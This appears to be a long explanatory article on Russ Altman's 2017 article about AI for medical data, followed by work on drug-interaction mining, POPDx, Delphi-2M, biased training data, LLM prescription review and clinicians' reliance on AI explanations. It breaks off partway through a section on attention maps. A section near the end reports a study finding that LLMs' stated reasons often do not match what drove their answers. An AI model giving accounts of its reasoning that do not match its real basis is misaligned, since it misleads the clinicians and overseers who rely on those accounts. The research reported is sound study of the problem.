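# Russ Altman's 2017 article on AI systems for interpreting complex medical datasets

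## What the 2017 article says

*Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for interpreting complex medical datasets* is a two-page article by Russ Altman, a physician and bioengineer at Stanford University. It appeared in May 2017 in *Clinical Pharmacology and Therapeutics*, a journal about how drugs act in people, and covers what AI can do with medical data and what makes that hard. Much of this data is in electronic health records, the digital files of diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and notes that hospitals keep for care and billing. Most of it is not used again. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mike Barlow, for *AI and medicine* (2016), that doctors rarely look at it again unless the same patient returns.

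The usual tool for getting more information from medical data is machine learning, in which a program learns a rule from examples. Older medical programs such as MYCIN, which researchers built at Stanford in the 1970s to identify infections, used rules that people had written by hand.

Altman holds an MD and a PhD in medical information sciences, according to Stanford HAI's *Russ Altman*, a profile from the university's institute for human-centered AI. His laboratory works on pharmacogenomics, the study of how inherited genetic differences change a person's response to drugs. On his Stanford University page, *Russ B. Altman, MD, PhD*, he lists himself as an attending physician on a pharmacogenomics consult service. He is a past president of the American Society for Clinical Pharmacology and Therapeutics, whose journal published the article. He has also chaired the board of scientists that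 advises the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, and co-founded a company, Personalis. He therefore has some direct experience of two of the obstacles he lists, regulation and economics.

The article runs two pages (585–586), so it is an overview rather than a systematic review of the literature. This account is based on the published abstract, which has one sentence each on capabilities, technical challenges and social challenges.

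### Three capabilities

According to Altman (2017), recent algorithms can "find hidden patterns in data", classify objects by their measured characteristics, and associate similar patients, diseases or drugs by their shared features. The abstract gives no examples, so the ones below are invented, except where a name is attached.

A program can find patterns in medical data that nobody told it to look for. For example, a hospital might give a program the blood tests and prescriptions of 5,000 people with asthma, and the program might find 600 who have an unusually high count of one type of white blood cell and keep needing stronger inhalers. These patients may have a separate disease that causes the same wheeze. Or perhaps they all gave blood at one clinic, where the machine reads high and the doctors prescribe freely. The program cannot determine which explanation is right from the numbers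 alone, so somebody has to check.

In classification, a program learns from cases that people have already labeled. Suppose pathologists have marked 1,000 liver samples as scarred and 1,000 as healthy. For each sample, the program also has the patient's age and three results from an ordinary blood test. It adjusts the weight it gives each number until its rule matches as many of the pathologists' labels as possible. It then applies the rule to new patients, who may be able to avoid a liver biopsy. One real use from the period was reading lung scans. Nate Sauder, chief scientist of the company Enlitic, told Barlow that a small tumor and a tiny vein look very similar in a single slice of a scan. He said Enlitic's software identified lung nodules 40 to 50 percent more accurately than a radiologist, though this is the company's figure for its own product.

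Association by similarity needs a way to measure similarity. A simple measure divides the number of features two things share by the total number of distinct features they have between them. Say drugs A and B both cause dry mouth, drowsiness and constipation, but A also causes blurred vision and B also causes weight gain. They share three of five side effects, so their similarity is 0.6. That is a hint that the two drugs act on the same protein in the body, even if doctors prescribe A for allergies and B for depression. The same calculation works for patients, and Xing expected that a doctor would be able to search millions of records for similar patients in seconds. The hard part is choosing the features. Two people can match in age, weight and diagnosis but differ in the one gene that controls how fast the liver breaks down a drug, which may matter more than the other features when a doctor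 prescribes it.

These abilities overlap, since the asthma program also grouped patients by what they had in common. In practice, they differ in what the user provides: a large amount of data, a set of cases with known answers, or a single case to match with similar ones.

The claims in the abstract are fairly modest. Nine months before the article, Altman had told Barlow much the same thing, that machine learning was especially useful for finding patterns in large sets of biological data. He had also called it "intriguing" that computers might come to rival humans at recognizing new knowledge and using it for discovery, but the abstract contains nothing that ambitious.

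### What stands in the way

Altman's technical challenges are "complex and heterogeneous datasets", noisy ones, and "explaining their output to users".

Heterogeneous data are data of different kinds or from different sources, such as genomes, notes and scans, which people and machines record in different ways. Even a single blood test can be reported in different units. Laboratories use creatinine, a waste product, to judge how well the kidneys work. Some report it in milligrams per deciliter, where a healthy result is around 1, and others in micromoles per liter, where the same result is around 88. A program that pools the two without converting them will find large differences in kidney health that only reflect which laboratory did the test. Units are easy to convert, but a genome is a string of about three billion letters, a scan is a grid of brightness values and a discharge note is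 a page of abbreviations, and there is no obvious common scale for comparing them.

Noisy data have errors, gaps or irrelevant variation that can hide a real pattern or create a false one. Health records have plenty of all three, partly because hospitals keep them for billing as well as for care. A doctor who orders a test to rule out lupus may enter the code for lupus to justify the order, and the record then shows a disease that the patient never had. Doctors also order more tests for patients they are worried about, so a missing result is weak evidence of health. Random errors mostly cancel out over many patients, but an error that always goes in the same direction, such as a clinic machine that reads high, remains in a dataset of any size, and more data only makes the false pattern look more certain.

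The remaining technical challenge, explanation, differs from these because it concerns what comes out of a system. The related technical term is interpretability, meaning how far people can find out what inside a model produced a given output. This is easy in the liver example because the rule has four weights, and a physician can see that, say, a low platelet count drove the score. A deep learning model passes data through many layers of simple computing units and may have millions of weights, so a list of them would not explain the output to anyone. Altman's phrase is about users, which is a slightly different problem. A physician can find an explanation clear and convincing even if it has little to do with how the model reached its answer, and a full technical account could be accurate but useless at the bedside. Altman returned to the question of opening this "black box" after language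 models had arrived.

The abstract gives the social challenges in a bare list of five. The questions that usually come under each are these:

- Intellectual property. Patients supply the data, a hospital stores it and a company builds the model. Each has some claim on the result.
- Data provenance, the record of where data came from, who collected it and what they did to it. This could pass for a technical matter. It is also how anyone would find out whether the patients had agreed to the use, which may be why Altman files it with the social challenges.
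- Regulation. Software that steers treatment can count as a medical device, and its maker then has to satisfy an agency such as the FDA. Josh Patterson of the software company Skymind complained to Barlow that such rules make it hard for smaller companies to compete.
- Economics. Somebody has to pay for the system, and whoever pays may not be whoever gains. A program that keeps patients out of the hospital costs money to a hospital that earns by the visit.
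- Liability. If a physician follows a bad recommendation and the patient comes to harm, it is unclear whether the physician, the hospital or the developer should pay.

In Barlow's report, Balaji Krishnapuram of IBM Watson Health named four obstacles: confusion over who owns medical data and how to keep it private, payment that rewards the volume of care, unclear liability, and the difficulty of running trials when each patient gets a personal treatment plan. Three of the four overlap with Altman's list, which is probably best read as a summary of concerns that informed people already had in 2016 and 2017. Altman was still raising some of these concerns when he testified to the US Senate in 2025.

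### The 2015 essay in *Nature*

Two years before the article, Altman wrote at more length about the same hopes, and about one further danger, in his essay "Distribute AI benefits fairly". The essay was his part of *Robotics* (2015), a comment in *Nature* in which four researchers described their concerns about intelligent machines and proposed ways to reduce the risks to society.

The essay suggests that clustering, which means sorting cases into groups by similarity, could redefine diseases. It might split one diagnosis into several, as with the hypothetical asthma patients, or join diagnoses that look different but arise from the same underlying defect. This would change the categories themselves, not just help doctors apply them, and so affect who should get which drug.

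Altman also imagined a physician calling up a "virtual cohort" of similar past patients during a consultation, with data on their treatments and outcomes. This is appealing because clinical trials often leave out old people and people with several illnesses, while a large enough collection of records will include some of them. But doctors chose the treatments in those records, for reasons the records may not include. Suppose that of 100 similar patients, 40 took drug A and 60 took drug B, and those on A did better. A may be the better drug, or doctors may have given it to the patients who looked strong enough to tolerate it. A trial reduces this problem by assigning drugs at random, so that strong patients end up in both groups.

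Altman's concern about fairness was that care could become two-tiered, with advanced decision systems available to people who can pay but not to the poor. Unequal access could cause this even if the systems worked perfectly for everyone.

Altman was also concerned that clinicians would be unable to understand and explain the output of the best systems. Deep learning was especially hard to explain, and he saw an awkward trade-off because better systems are often harder to explain. Of the essay's two concerns, only explanation reappears in the 2017 abstract.

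### What the abstract leaves out

Fairness is missing from the abstract, and so are validation, privacy and any mention of systems that converse or write.

Validation means testing a system on data or patients it was not built on, to see whether its results hold. Suppose the liver rule catches 90 percent of scarred livers and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy ones. In the 2,000 original samples, half of them scarred, it flags 900 scarred livers and 100 healthy ones, so 90 percent of its flags are correct. A clinic then uses the same rule on 2,000 ordinary patients, of whom only 100 have scarring. It flags 90 of those and 190 of the 1,900 healthy people, so only about 32 percent of its flags are correct. The share falls because scarring is rarer among the clinic's patients. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the error rates stay the same in new patients, and often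 they do not.

Privacy is related to intellectual property and provenance but separate from them. A hospital can own its records, know exactly where they came from, and still have no right to show them to a software company.

The absence of conversational systems is the easiest to understand. The three capabilities produce a group, a label or a match, not written advice. Physicians could not yet use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions and write in ordinary language. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, in June 2017, a month after Altman's article.

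The abstract's omissions do not show that Altman overlooked these topics. Three sentences cannot cover everything in a two-page article, and the article itself may well discuss any of them. His other work is better evidence on fairness. Fairness was the headline of his 2015 *Nature* essay, and in 2020, according to Stanford HAI, he co-wrote a policy brief on how little of the country is represented in the data behind medical-imaging systems.

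## Finding drug effects and disease risks in patient records

Altman's laboratory was searching medical data for hidden patterns well before 2017, and one of its best-known results shows how hard it can be to tell a real pattern from a false one. In 2011 Nicholas Tatonetti, a doctoral student in the laboratory, published evidence with Altman and colleagues that two very common drugs, the antidepressant paroxetine and the cholesterol-lowering drug pravastatin, raise blood glucose when people take them together.

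### Paroxetine and pravastatin

The work began with the FDA's database of adverse-event reports, in which doctors, patients and drug companies describe harm they suspect a drug has caused. Counting reports is a poor way to find a harmful combination, because a doctor whose patient has rising glucose will usually blame diet or diabetes before two drugs that nobody suspects, and so files no report. The Stanford group instead started with drugs already known to disturb glucose and identified which other side effects tended to appear in reports about them. They then looked for pairs of drugs whose reports showed a similar pattern of side effects, whether or not the reports mentioned glucose, and found that paroxetine with pravastatin stood out.

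A match like this is only a hint, because a thousand drugs make 499,500 possible pairs and some will match by chance. Patients who take both drugs may also have high glucose for other reasons. GSK, which developed paroxetine, says in its study registration *Type II Diabetes Mellitus in Patients Exposed to Pravastatin and Paroxetine* that depression is about twice as common in people with diabetes and that paroxetine tends to cause weight gain. Doctors prescribe pravastatin to people at risk of heart disease, many of whom have diabetes or are close to it.

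The group then checked this hint against electronic health records from three hospital systems in different places. They found 239 patients, 104 with diabetes and 135 without, who had taken both drugs and had glucose tests from before and after. Glucose rose by an average of 19 milligrams per deciliter overall and 48 in the patients with diabetes. A normal fasting level is below 100, and 126 or more indicates diabetes.

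Comparing patients with themselves controls for anything that stays the same over the period, such as genes. The researchers also looked at patients on only one of the drugs, and at patients on other pairings of a statin (pravastatin's class) with an SSRI (paroxetine's class). Neither set of patients had a similar rise. This is good evidence against the depression and heart-risk explanations, which should apply to the other pairings too. Using three hospital systems makes it unlikely that one badly calibrated machine produced the result.

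The data still contained some noise. These were random glucose tests, so a patient could have just eaten lunch. Someone who has just started a second drug may also be getting sicker anyway.

A later team at the Palo Alto Medical Foundation looked for the effect in other patients, comparing 65 observations from patients on the pair with 2,084 from patients on 19 other statin and SSRI pairings. After adjusting for age, sex, weight and body mass index, the team found no significant difference in random glucose, fasting glucose or HbA1c, a blood marker of average glucose over about three months. But it had only 65 observations for the pair and compared different people instead of the same people before and after treatment, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

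A much larger study used two US insurance databases, with about 289,000 and 443,000 new users of either drug. The design matches the one that GSK registered, so this was probably the company's own study. People on both drugs developed type 2 diabetes at 1.05 times the rate of people on pravastatin alone in one database (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.44) and 0.94 times in the other (0.90 to 0.97). The apparent 6 percent benefit in the second database seems more likely to come from some difference between the groups that the insurance data did not capture than from paroxetine protecting against diabetes, and such a difference can also hide a small harm. The registered plan also excluded anyone who already had diabetes, the group with the largest rise in 2011. The study is therefore decent evidence that the pair does not cause many new cases of diabetes, at least over the short follow-up,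 but it does not show how the pair affects people who already have the disease.

The best support for the interaction comes from rats. Researchers gave diabetic rats paroxetine, pravastatin, or both for 28 days. The combination raised glucose and lowered insulin, and each drug reached a higher concentration in the blood when the other was present. In a separate test on insulin-producing cells, paroxetine reduced insulin release. These results suggest that pravastatin increases the body's exposure to paroxetine, which then suppresses insulin. However, the rats got 10 milligrams of paroxetine per kilogram of body weight, while a typical human dose is about 0.3 milligrams per kilogram. Rats clear many drugs faster than people do, so the effective difference is smaller, but it is probably still large.

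More than a decade later, the question remains unsettled. A review, *Statins and Antidepressants* (2022), lists the rise in glucose as a possible concern for patients at risk of diabetes. *Risk of hyperglycemia with different statins by type and dose* (October 2026) analyzed the FDA's reports again and found no sign of a problem when pravastatin was the main suspect. Only 48 of 4,660 pravastatin reports involved high glucose, and the odds were 0.75 times those for other drugs, compared with 6.11 times for atorvastatin, another statin. But this analysis covers single drugs, so it has little bearing on the pair. The atorvastatin figure may also be partly inflated, because many American patients sued its maker over diabetes, and lawsuits tend to generate reports.

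The interaction looks doubtful for most patients but possible for those with diabetes. None of these studies was a randomized trial, which would be needed to settle the question.

### POPDx and missing diagnoses

Altman's group later tried a much broader task, scoring every patient for every disease at once. *POPDx* (Yang, Wang and Altman, 2022) used UK Biobank, a research collection of health data on about 500,000 British volunteers. The Biobank's standardized diagnosis codes come from hospital stays, so a person with asthma who has only seen doctors as an outpatient may have no code for it. POPDx estimates which codes are missing. A researcher studying the genetics of a rare disease could use it to find more people who probably have it.

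The group combined different kinds of data by converting everything into 38,663 yes-or-no variables. They divided measurements such as blood pressure into ranges and recorded a yes for the range each person fell in. This puts laboratory tests, medical history and questionnaires about work and lifestyle in the same format, but it makes two people at opposite ends of one range look identical.

The program then calculates the probability that a person has each of 1,538 diagnoses:

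$$L_j = \sigma(p\,W_1 W_2\,U_j^T)$$

Here $p$ is the person's list of yes-or-no answers. $W_1$ condenses the list to 150 numbers, and $W_2$ turns those into a point in a space with 1,268 dimensions. $U_j$ is the position of disease $j$ in the same space, and $\sigma$ converts the match between the person's point and the disease's position into a probability. The program learns $W_1$ and $W_2$ from the data, about six million weights in all, compared with almost 60 million if each disease had a separate rule.

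The group calculated each disease's position without using patient data. They derived 768 of the coordinates from the disease's written description, using BioBERT, an early language model for biomedical text, and the other 500 from its place in the official tree of diagnoses. This lets POPDx score a disease with no examples in its training data. For example, a rare skin infection will be close to other skin conditions, so patients who resemble people with those conditions get a higher score for it.

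Yang and colleagues trained POPDx on 219,604 people and tested it on 86,321 others. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the program scores a random person with a disease higher than a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. POPDx averaged 0.81 for diseases of the circulatory system and 0.93 for pregnancy and childbirth. For diseases with no training examples, its AUC was 0.68.

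The group reports that POPDx's AUC of 0.68 is 74 percent better than that of logistic regression, a standard statistical method. That implies an AUC of about 0.39 for logistic regression, which is worse than guessing. Logistic regression learns from examples and had none here, so outperforming it is little evidence that POPDx works well. Compared with 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, POPDx's result is better than chance but weak.

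Like the hypothetical liver rule, it would also look weaker in use, because the tests had one person with the disease for every ten without. If a program catches half of the true cases and wrongly flags 20 percent of everyone else, a fifth of its flags are correct at that ratio, but only about one in 400 is correct when one person in 1,000 has the disease. Such flags might still help a researcher who can check the candidates, but a doctor could not act on them.

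A more basic problem is that the test could not include the people POPDx is for, the 100,000 or so without hospital codes. They are probably healthier on average than the 392,246 people in the study, who all had codes. The codes are not fully reliable either. Yang and colleagues say they would have preferred diagnoses that physicians had checked by hand, but the data did not allow it. They also did not test POPDx outside UK Biobank. About 94 percent of the people in the study were white, and the average age was 71.

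In his Senate testimony, *AI's Potential to Deliver Better Patient Care and Accelerate Drug Discovery*, Altman (2025) cited POPDx as a prototype that predicts a patient's risk for every disease. He called it a first step toward a dashboard that would show physicians which diseases a patient is likely to develop. Calling it a first step is fair, but the published program estimates which diagnoses belong in a patient's current record, and nobody tested whether it could predict who would become ill later.

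### Delphi-2M and future disease

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They adapted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that predicts the next piece of a text, to predict the next event in a person's medical history. Their model, Delphi-2M, takes a person's diagnoses, the age at which each was first recorded, and their sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. It gives a daily rate for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. It has 2.2 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models.

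The rates determine what is likely to happen next and when. If one woman's rates add up to 0.2 events a year, including 0.01 for death, her expected wait for the next event is five years, and there is a 5 percent chance that the event is her death. The program can draw an event and a date at random from these rates, add them to her history, and repeat the process to simulate a possible future.

The researchers trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 people in UK Biobank. Its average AUC for the next diagnosis was about 0.76 on the other 100,639 people, after allowing for age and sex, and fell to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. The model roughly matched the risk scores that doctors already use for cardiovascular disease and dementia, but it predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, a single cheap blood test.

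Delphi-2M's simulated health histories were much more accurate for whole populations than for individuals. Starting from people's records at age 60, about 17 percent of the diagnoses it generated for the first year were correct, falling to under 14 percent after 20 years. Predictions based on age and sex alone were correct 12 to 13 percent of the time. Across whole populations, the simulated disease rates for ages 70 to 75 were close to the real ones. The model may therefore be more useful for planning hospital services than for telling patients what to expect. Altman also cited this work in his testimony, as an example of tools that could tell patients how likely they are to develop a disease.

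Shmatko and colleagues ran Delphi-2M on the records of 1.93 million Danes without retraining it. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test in which the model had to predict new diagnoses in UK Biobank after a gap of a year. The model therefore performed almost as well in another country, even though the Danish records had nothing on weight, smoking or drinking. But Denmark, like Britain, is a rich northern European country with public health care, and the researchers matched the age range and removed codes that UK Biobank did not use. The result is little guide to how well Delphi-2M would do in Nigeria or even Mississippi.

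Delphi-2M also learned patterns that reflect how its data were collected. UK Biobank combines hospital records, family doctors' records, registries and people's own reports, and many participants lack one or more of these. Septicemia, a dangerous blood infection, is nearly always recorded through hospital data. The model predicted it at eight times the rate in people who had any other hospital record as in people who had none. Part of this difference is real, because people who have been in the hospital are sicker, but part arises because septicemia usually goes unrecorded when a person's hospital records are missing.

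The model did only slightly worse in the Danish test. The Danish diagnoses come mainly from a single national hospital register, so a model that relied heavily on the mix of British sources should have done much worse there. This suggests that most of the model's ability to rank people by risk comes from real patterns of disease. The test doesn't give the same support to the rates themselves, and a doctor should be wary of telling anyone that their risk is eight times normal.

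### Which patients supply the data

Both models learned from volunteers who were mostly white and, on average, richer and better educated than other British people. American training data are uneven in a different way. In *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) summarized their earlier *JAMA* count of studies. They found 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that used US patients to train deep learning systems for diagnosis from images. In 56 of these, they could trace at least one group of patients to a particular state.

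| State | Studies, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| California | 22 |
| Massachusetts | 15 |
| New York | 14 |
| Pennsylvania | 5 |
| Maryland | 4 |
| Texas | 1 |
| Florida | 0 |

According to Stanford HAI, 71 percent of the 56 studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60 percent used patients only from those three states, which have about a fifth of the US population. Ten other states appeared once or twice, and 34 did not appear at all.

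In 2025 Altman told the Senate that "over 50% of AI systems are trained on data from just three states". If he meant systems that used any data from those states, the count is about 40 studies, or 71 percent of the 56 and 54 percent of the full 74. If he meant systems that used data only from those states, it is about 34 studies, or 60 percent of the 56 but 46 percent of the 74. "Over 50%" is therefore a cautious figure on most readings. Generalizing from 74 published studies of image-based diagnosis, the newest from 2019, to all "AI systems" in 2025 is a bigger stretch.

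The count also does not measure how much harm the imbalance does. Kaushal and colleagues argue that geography is correlated with diet, exposure to chemicals, income and ethnicity, any of which could make a system less accurate elsewhere. This is plausible. For example, histoplasmosis, a fungal infection common around the Ohio and Mississippi rivers, can leave spots on the lungs that look like cancer. Scans from Boston and San Francisco will include few of these spots, so a program trained on them might lead to biopsies on healthy people in Ohio. But a broken wrist presumably looks much the same in every state, so the harm will vary a lot by task.

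Two newer reviews suggest that the broader problem persists, though neither repeats the count by state. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, from March 2026, covers 171 studies with 209,772 patients. Of the patient groups whose location was known, 29 percent came from China and 19 percent from the United States, mostly from wealthier regions or cities in both countries. No group came from a low-income country. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, from October 2025, found that 84 percent of 390 studies of clinical AI did not report their patients' ethnicity, including 44 percent of the American studies. Without that information, readers cannot tell which patients the system might fail.

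One proposed remedy is synthetic data, records of imaginary patients that a model generates after learning from real ones. Altman and Kara Liu reviewed such methods in 2025, including some that aim to correct for underrepresented groups. The strongest result is from Shmatko and colleagues, who trained a second version of Delphi-2M only on imaginary histories generated by the first. When tested on real people, it had an average AUC of 0.74, almost as good as the original. This is promising for privacy because a hospital might be able to share synthetic records when it cannot share real ones.

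It is much less clear that synthetic data can make up for people missing from a dataset. The POPDx training set had 4,459 Black participants, so it would include only four or five Black patients with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A model could generate 50,000 more, but all its information about how the disease differs in Black patients would still come from those four or five.

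## Language models as drug advisers, and whether they can explain themselves

POPDx and Delphi-2M produce scores and rates that a physician then has to interpret. Altman expected AI to do more of the work itself in *Cautiously optimistic*, Stanford Medicine's 2023 collection of forecasts. He said it would move from analyzing biological datasets to being a "colleague/assistant" that helps to form hypotheses, test them and report the results. Explanation, which he had named as a technical challenge in 2017, was now one of his main hopes for the technology. He thought LLMs might transform the way patients learn about their diagnosis and treatment by putting both in plain English.

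In Stanford HAI's *Predictions for AI in 2025* (2024), Altman described a "general contractor" LLM that would deal with the human customer and pass parts of the problem to specialist LLMs. Some research groups now work roughly like this. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist interviewed in Stanford Report's *Agentic AI in biomedical research* (2026), says that an AI agent is the lead researcher on some projects, where it comes up with the idea, analyzes the data and writes the paper with some human supervision.

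Advising on drugs is a narrower job, and researchers can test it by giving models and pharmacists the same exam.

### An exam in prescription review

Hospital pharmacists review prescriptions for errors such as a wrong dose, a duplicated drug or a dangerous interaction. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested 18 LLMs on this task against 27 pharmacists from three hospitals. The models included versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen. The 100 questions came from textbooks for training clinical pharmacists, and the pharmacists had two hours to answer them without reference books.

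| | One right answer (51 questions) | Several right answers (10 questions) | Written review (39 questions, score from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 94% (Grok 4) | 80% (Qwen3-235B) | 0.43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Principal pharmacists (most senior) | 90% | 23% | 0.32 |
| Pharmacists (most junior) | 83% | 22% | 0.25 |

The best models beat the pharmacists on all three kinds of question. On questions with one right answer, Grok 4 got 48 of 51 and the principal pharmacists averaged 46, but there were only three of them, so this is weak evidence that the model is better than experts.

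The gap between the pharmacists and the models looks enormous on questions with several right answers, partly because the scoring is all or nothing. If the right answers are A, C and D, a pharmacist who picks only A and C gets no credit. On a measure that gives partial credit, the best models still led clearly, scoring about 0.94 to the pharmacists' 0.75 or so, but this comparison used only ten questions. Only the models took the full set of 230 questions with several right answers, and their best accuracy was 64 percent.

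The written reviews are the closest to the real job, and neither the pharmacists nor the models did well on them. An answer scored zero if it named the wrong type of error. Otherwise, most of the score depended on how fully the proposed fix covered the textbook's points and how closely it resembled the textbook's answer. This scoring favors long answers, but the pharmacists had an average of only 72 seconds per question. The models' instructions also defined all 14 types of error, so the comparison is only fair if the pharmacists had the same definitions.

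The team then trained a middling model, Qwen3-32B, on about 2,500 more cases. Its written score rose by almost 30 percent, and the model moved into first place on the full benchmark. The gain probably comes partly from better pharmacology and partly from practice at giving the expected kind of answer.

A bigger limitation is that textbook cases contain the facts needed to solve them and few others. A real record may list a drug the patient no longer takes, or omit the reason a specialist chose an unusual dose. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested an LLM on the records of 277 patients in Britain's National Health Service. The LLM flagged every patient who had a problem, but it got all the issues and remedies right for only 46.9 percent of patients. Most of its failures involved the patient's context. An LLM like this could be useful for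 screening, with a person making the decision. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a study by Ong and colleagues in which LLM screening plus a physician's review caught more medication errors than either did alone.

The models in the pharmacist comparison are also well over a year old. *DrugRAG* (Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues, 2025) tested some newer ones on 141 practice questions for the US pharmacist licensing exam. GPT-5 answered 92 percent correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 87 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 75 percent. These results suggest that newer models can answer many questions about drugs, but licensing questions are a poor test of prescription review. GPT-4o scored 81 percent on the licensing questions, yet its written reviews in the pharmacist comparison scored 0.23, below even those of the junior pharmacists.

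### Three things called explanation

Suppose a patient taking warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, gets a prescription for co-trimoxazole, and an LLM advises against the antibiotic. Someone who asks for an explanation might want any of three things.

The patient wants a medical explanation in plain words, such as "This antibiotic can make your blood thinner too strong, and you could bleed." LLMs write such explanations fluently. An explanation is good if it is accurate and the patient understands it.

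The physician wants reasons for the recommendation. Co-trimoxazole slows the enzyme that breaks down warfarin, so the physician should choose another antibiotic or check the patient's clotting within days. These reasons are good if they are true and help the physician decide whether to follow the advice.

A researcher or an auditor may want to know what inside the model produced the advice. The model may have learned which antibiotics affect the enzyme, or it may advise against combining almost any drug with warfarin because the word "warfarin" appears next to so many warnings in its training text. In both cases, it could give the physician the same correct paragraph about enzymes, because its training text contains many such paragraphs. The difference would appear only later, when the model advised against a safe antibiotic and gave an equally fluent reason.

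A model's fluency with patients is therefore weak evidence that its reasons will help physicians, and even weaker evidence that those reasons describe how the model works. Researchers have to test each claim separately.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized experiment with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. For some cases they also saw a prediction from an AI image model, not an LLM. Half of the participants also got a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray had most influenced the prediction.

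The researchers had deliberately made some of the models faulty. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Heatmaps for such a model could highlight irrelevant features like low bone density, which should have been a warning to the clinicians.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. A normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. A faulty model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the faulty model, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have had no effect or prevented more than half of the harm, but they did not prevent all of it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*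 describes a smaller study of 35 neurosurgeons that also found little benefit from explanations. AI predictions raised the surgeons' accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and adding a visual explanation raised it only to 88.5.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how they led to it. An LLM can write out an argument, which should be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The step-by-step group was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without help and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw only a single diagnosis.

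Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors, but their data only partly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step arguments followed it 30 percent of the time. Those who saw a bare diagnosis followed it 25 to 31 percent of the time, so the argument did not make them noticeably better at rejecting bad advice. Radiologists who saw the list of five did much worse, with 63 to 80 percent adopting GPT-4's wrong first choice. The step-by-step group also had slightly better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases in that format and 75 percent when it gave a bare diagnosis. The group's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it seems to come at least partly from a greater willingness to accept good advice.

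Sources could help more than arguments, because a physician can check the sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an LLM system that answers dermatology questions with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered each question alone, then saw the system's answer and sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

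The citations were a useful signal overall. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one source supported the system's answer, the answer was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent otherwise. But physicians who had been right often gave up their answer when they thought a source supported the system's wrong one. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support for the system's wrong answer.

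The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A physician who has already decided to switch may also read the source more generously. But the pattern makes sense, because a physician who learns that sourced answers are usually right will trust them more, and so will be easier to mislead when a source only seems to support a wrong answer.

### Whether an LLM's stated reasons are its real ones

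All of these experiments tested how reasons affect people. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested whether a model's stated reasons match what determined its answer. They gave six LLMs 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and asked each model to list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed the listed concepts from the question one at a time, asked again, and counted a concept as a real cause if the answer changed. By this measure, only 23.3 percent of the listed concepts were real causes.

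The other 77 percent were not necessarily fabrications. Say a patient has crushing chest pain, an abnormal heart tracing and a high level of a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A good cardiologist uses all three clues but would still diagnose a heart attack if any one were missing, so the test would count all three as irrelevant. This may explain one of the paper's odder findings, that listed concepts mattered less often when the answer was correct (21 percent) than when it was wrong (40 percent). Correct answers are more common on easy questions, which probably have more redundant clues.

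There is also an error in the other direction, because some of the changes that the researchers attribute to a missing concept are probably random variation. When they repeated the same question ten times, the models departed from their usual answer in 4 to 27 percent of runs, depending on the model. This variation could also explain why the models that seemed most confident in an answer looked least faithful to their stated reasons.

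The study also has evidence that does not depend on removing anything. Two of the models, MiniMax and MedGemma, chose the same answer 94 percent of the time but shared only 9 percent of their listed concepts. Some of that difference may be wording, such as "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly". Even so, a hospital that uses two models to check each other should not treat their agreement as two independent lines of reasoning. The study gives good reason not to simply accept a model's account of itself, although the 23 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often that account is true. Bolla and colleagues note that they tested the models' behavior and did not examine their internal workings.

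### Looking inside the model

In *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (Lynch, 2025), Altman says that science has "an absolute mandate to open AI's black box", because scientists need to know how a model reached a prediction as well as whether it is accurate. He mentions two methods for doing this, attention maps and sparse autoencoders.

A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. At each layer, it updates each token's list with information from the other tokens, in different proportions. An attention map is a table of those proportions. In a sentence about warfarin and an antibiotic, for example, the map might show that "avoid" gets much of its information from "warfarin" and very little from the antibiotic.

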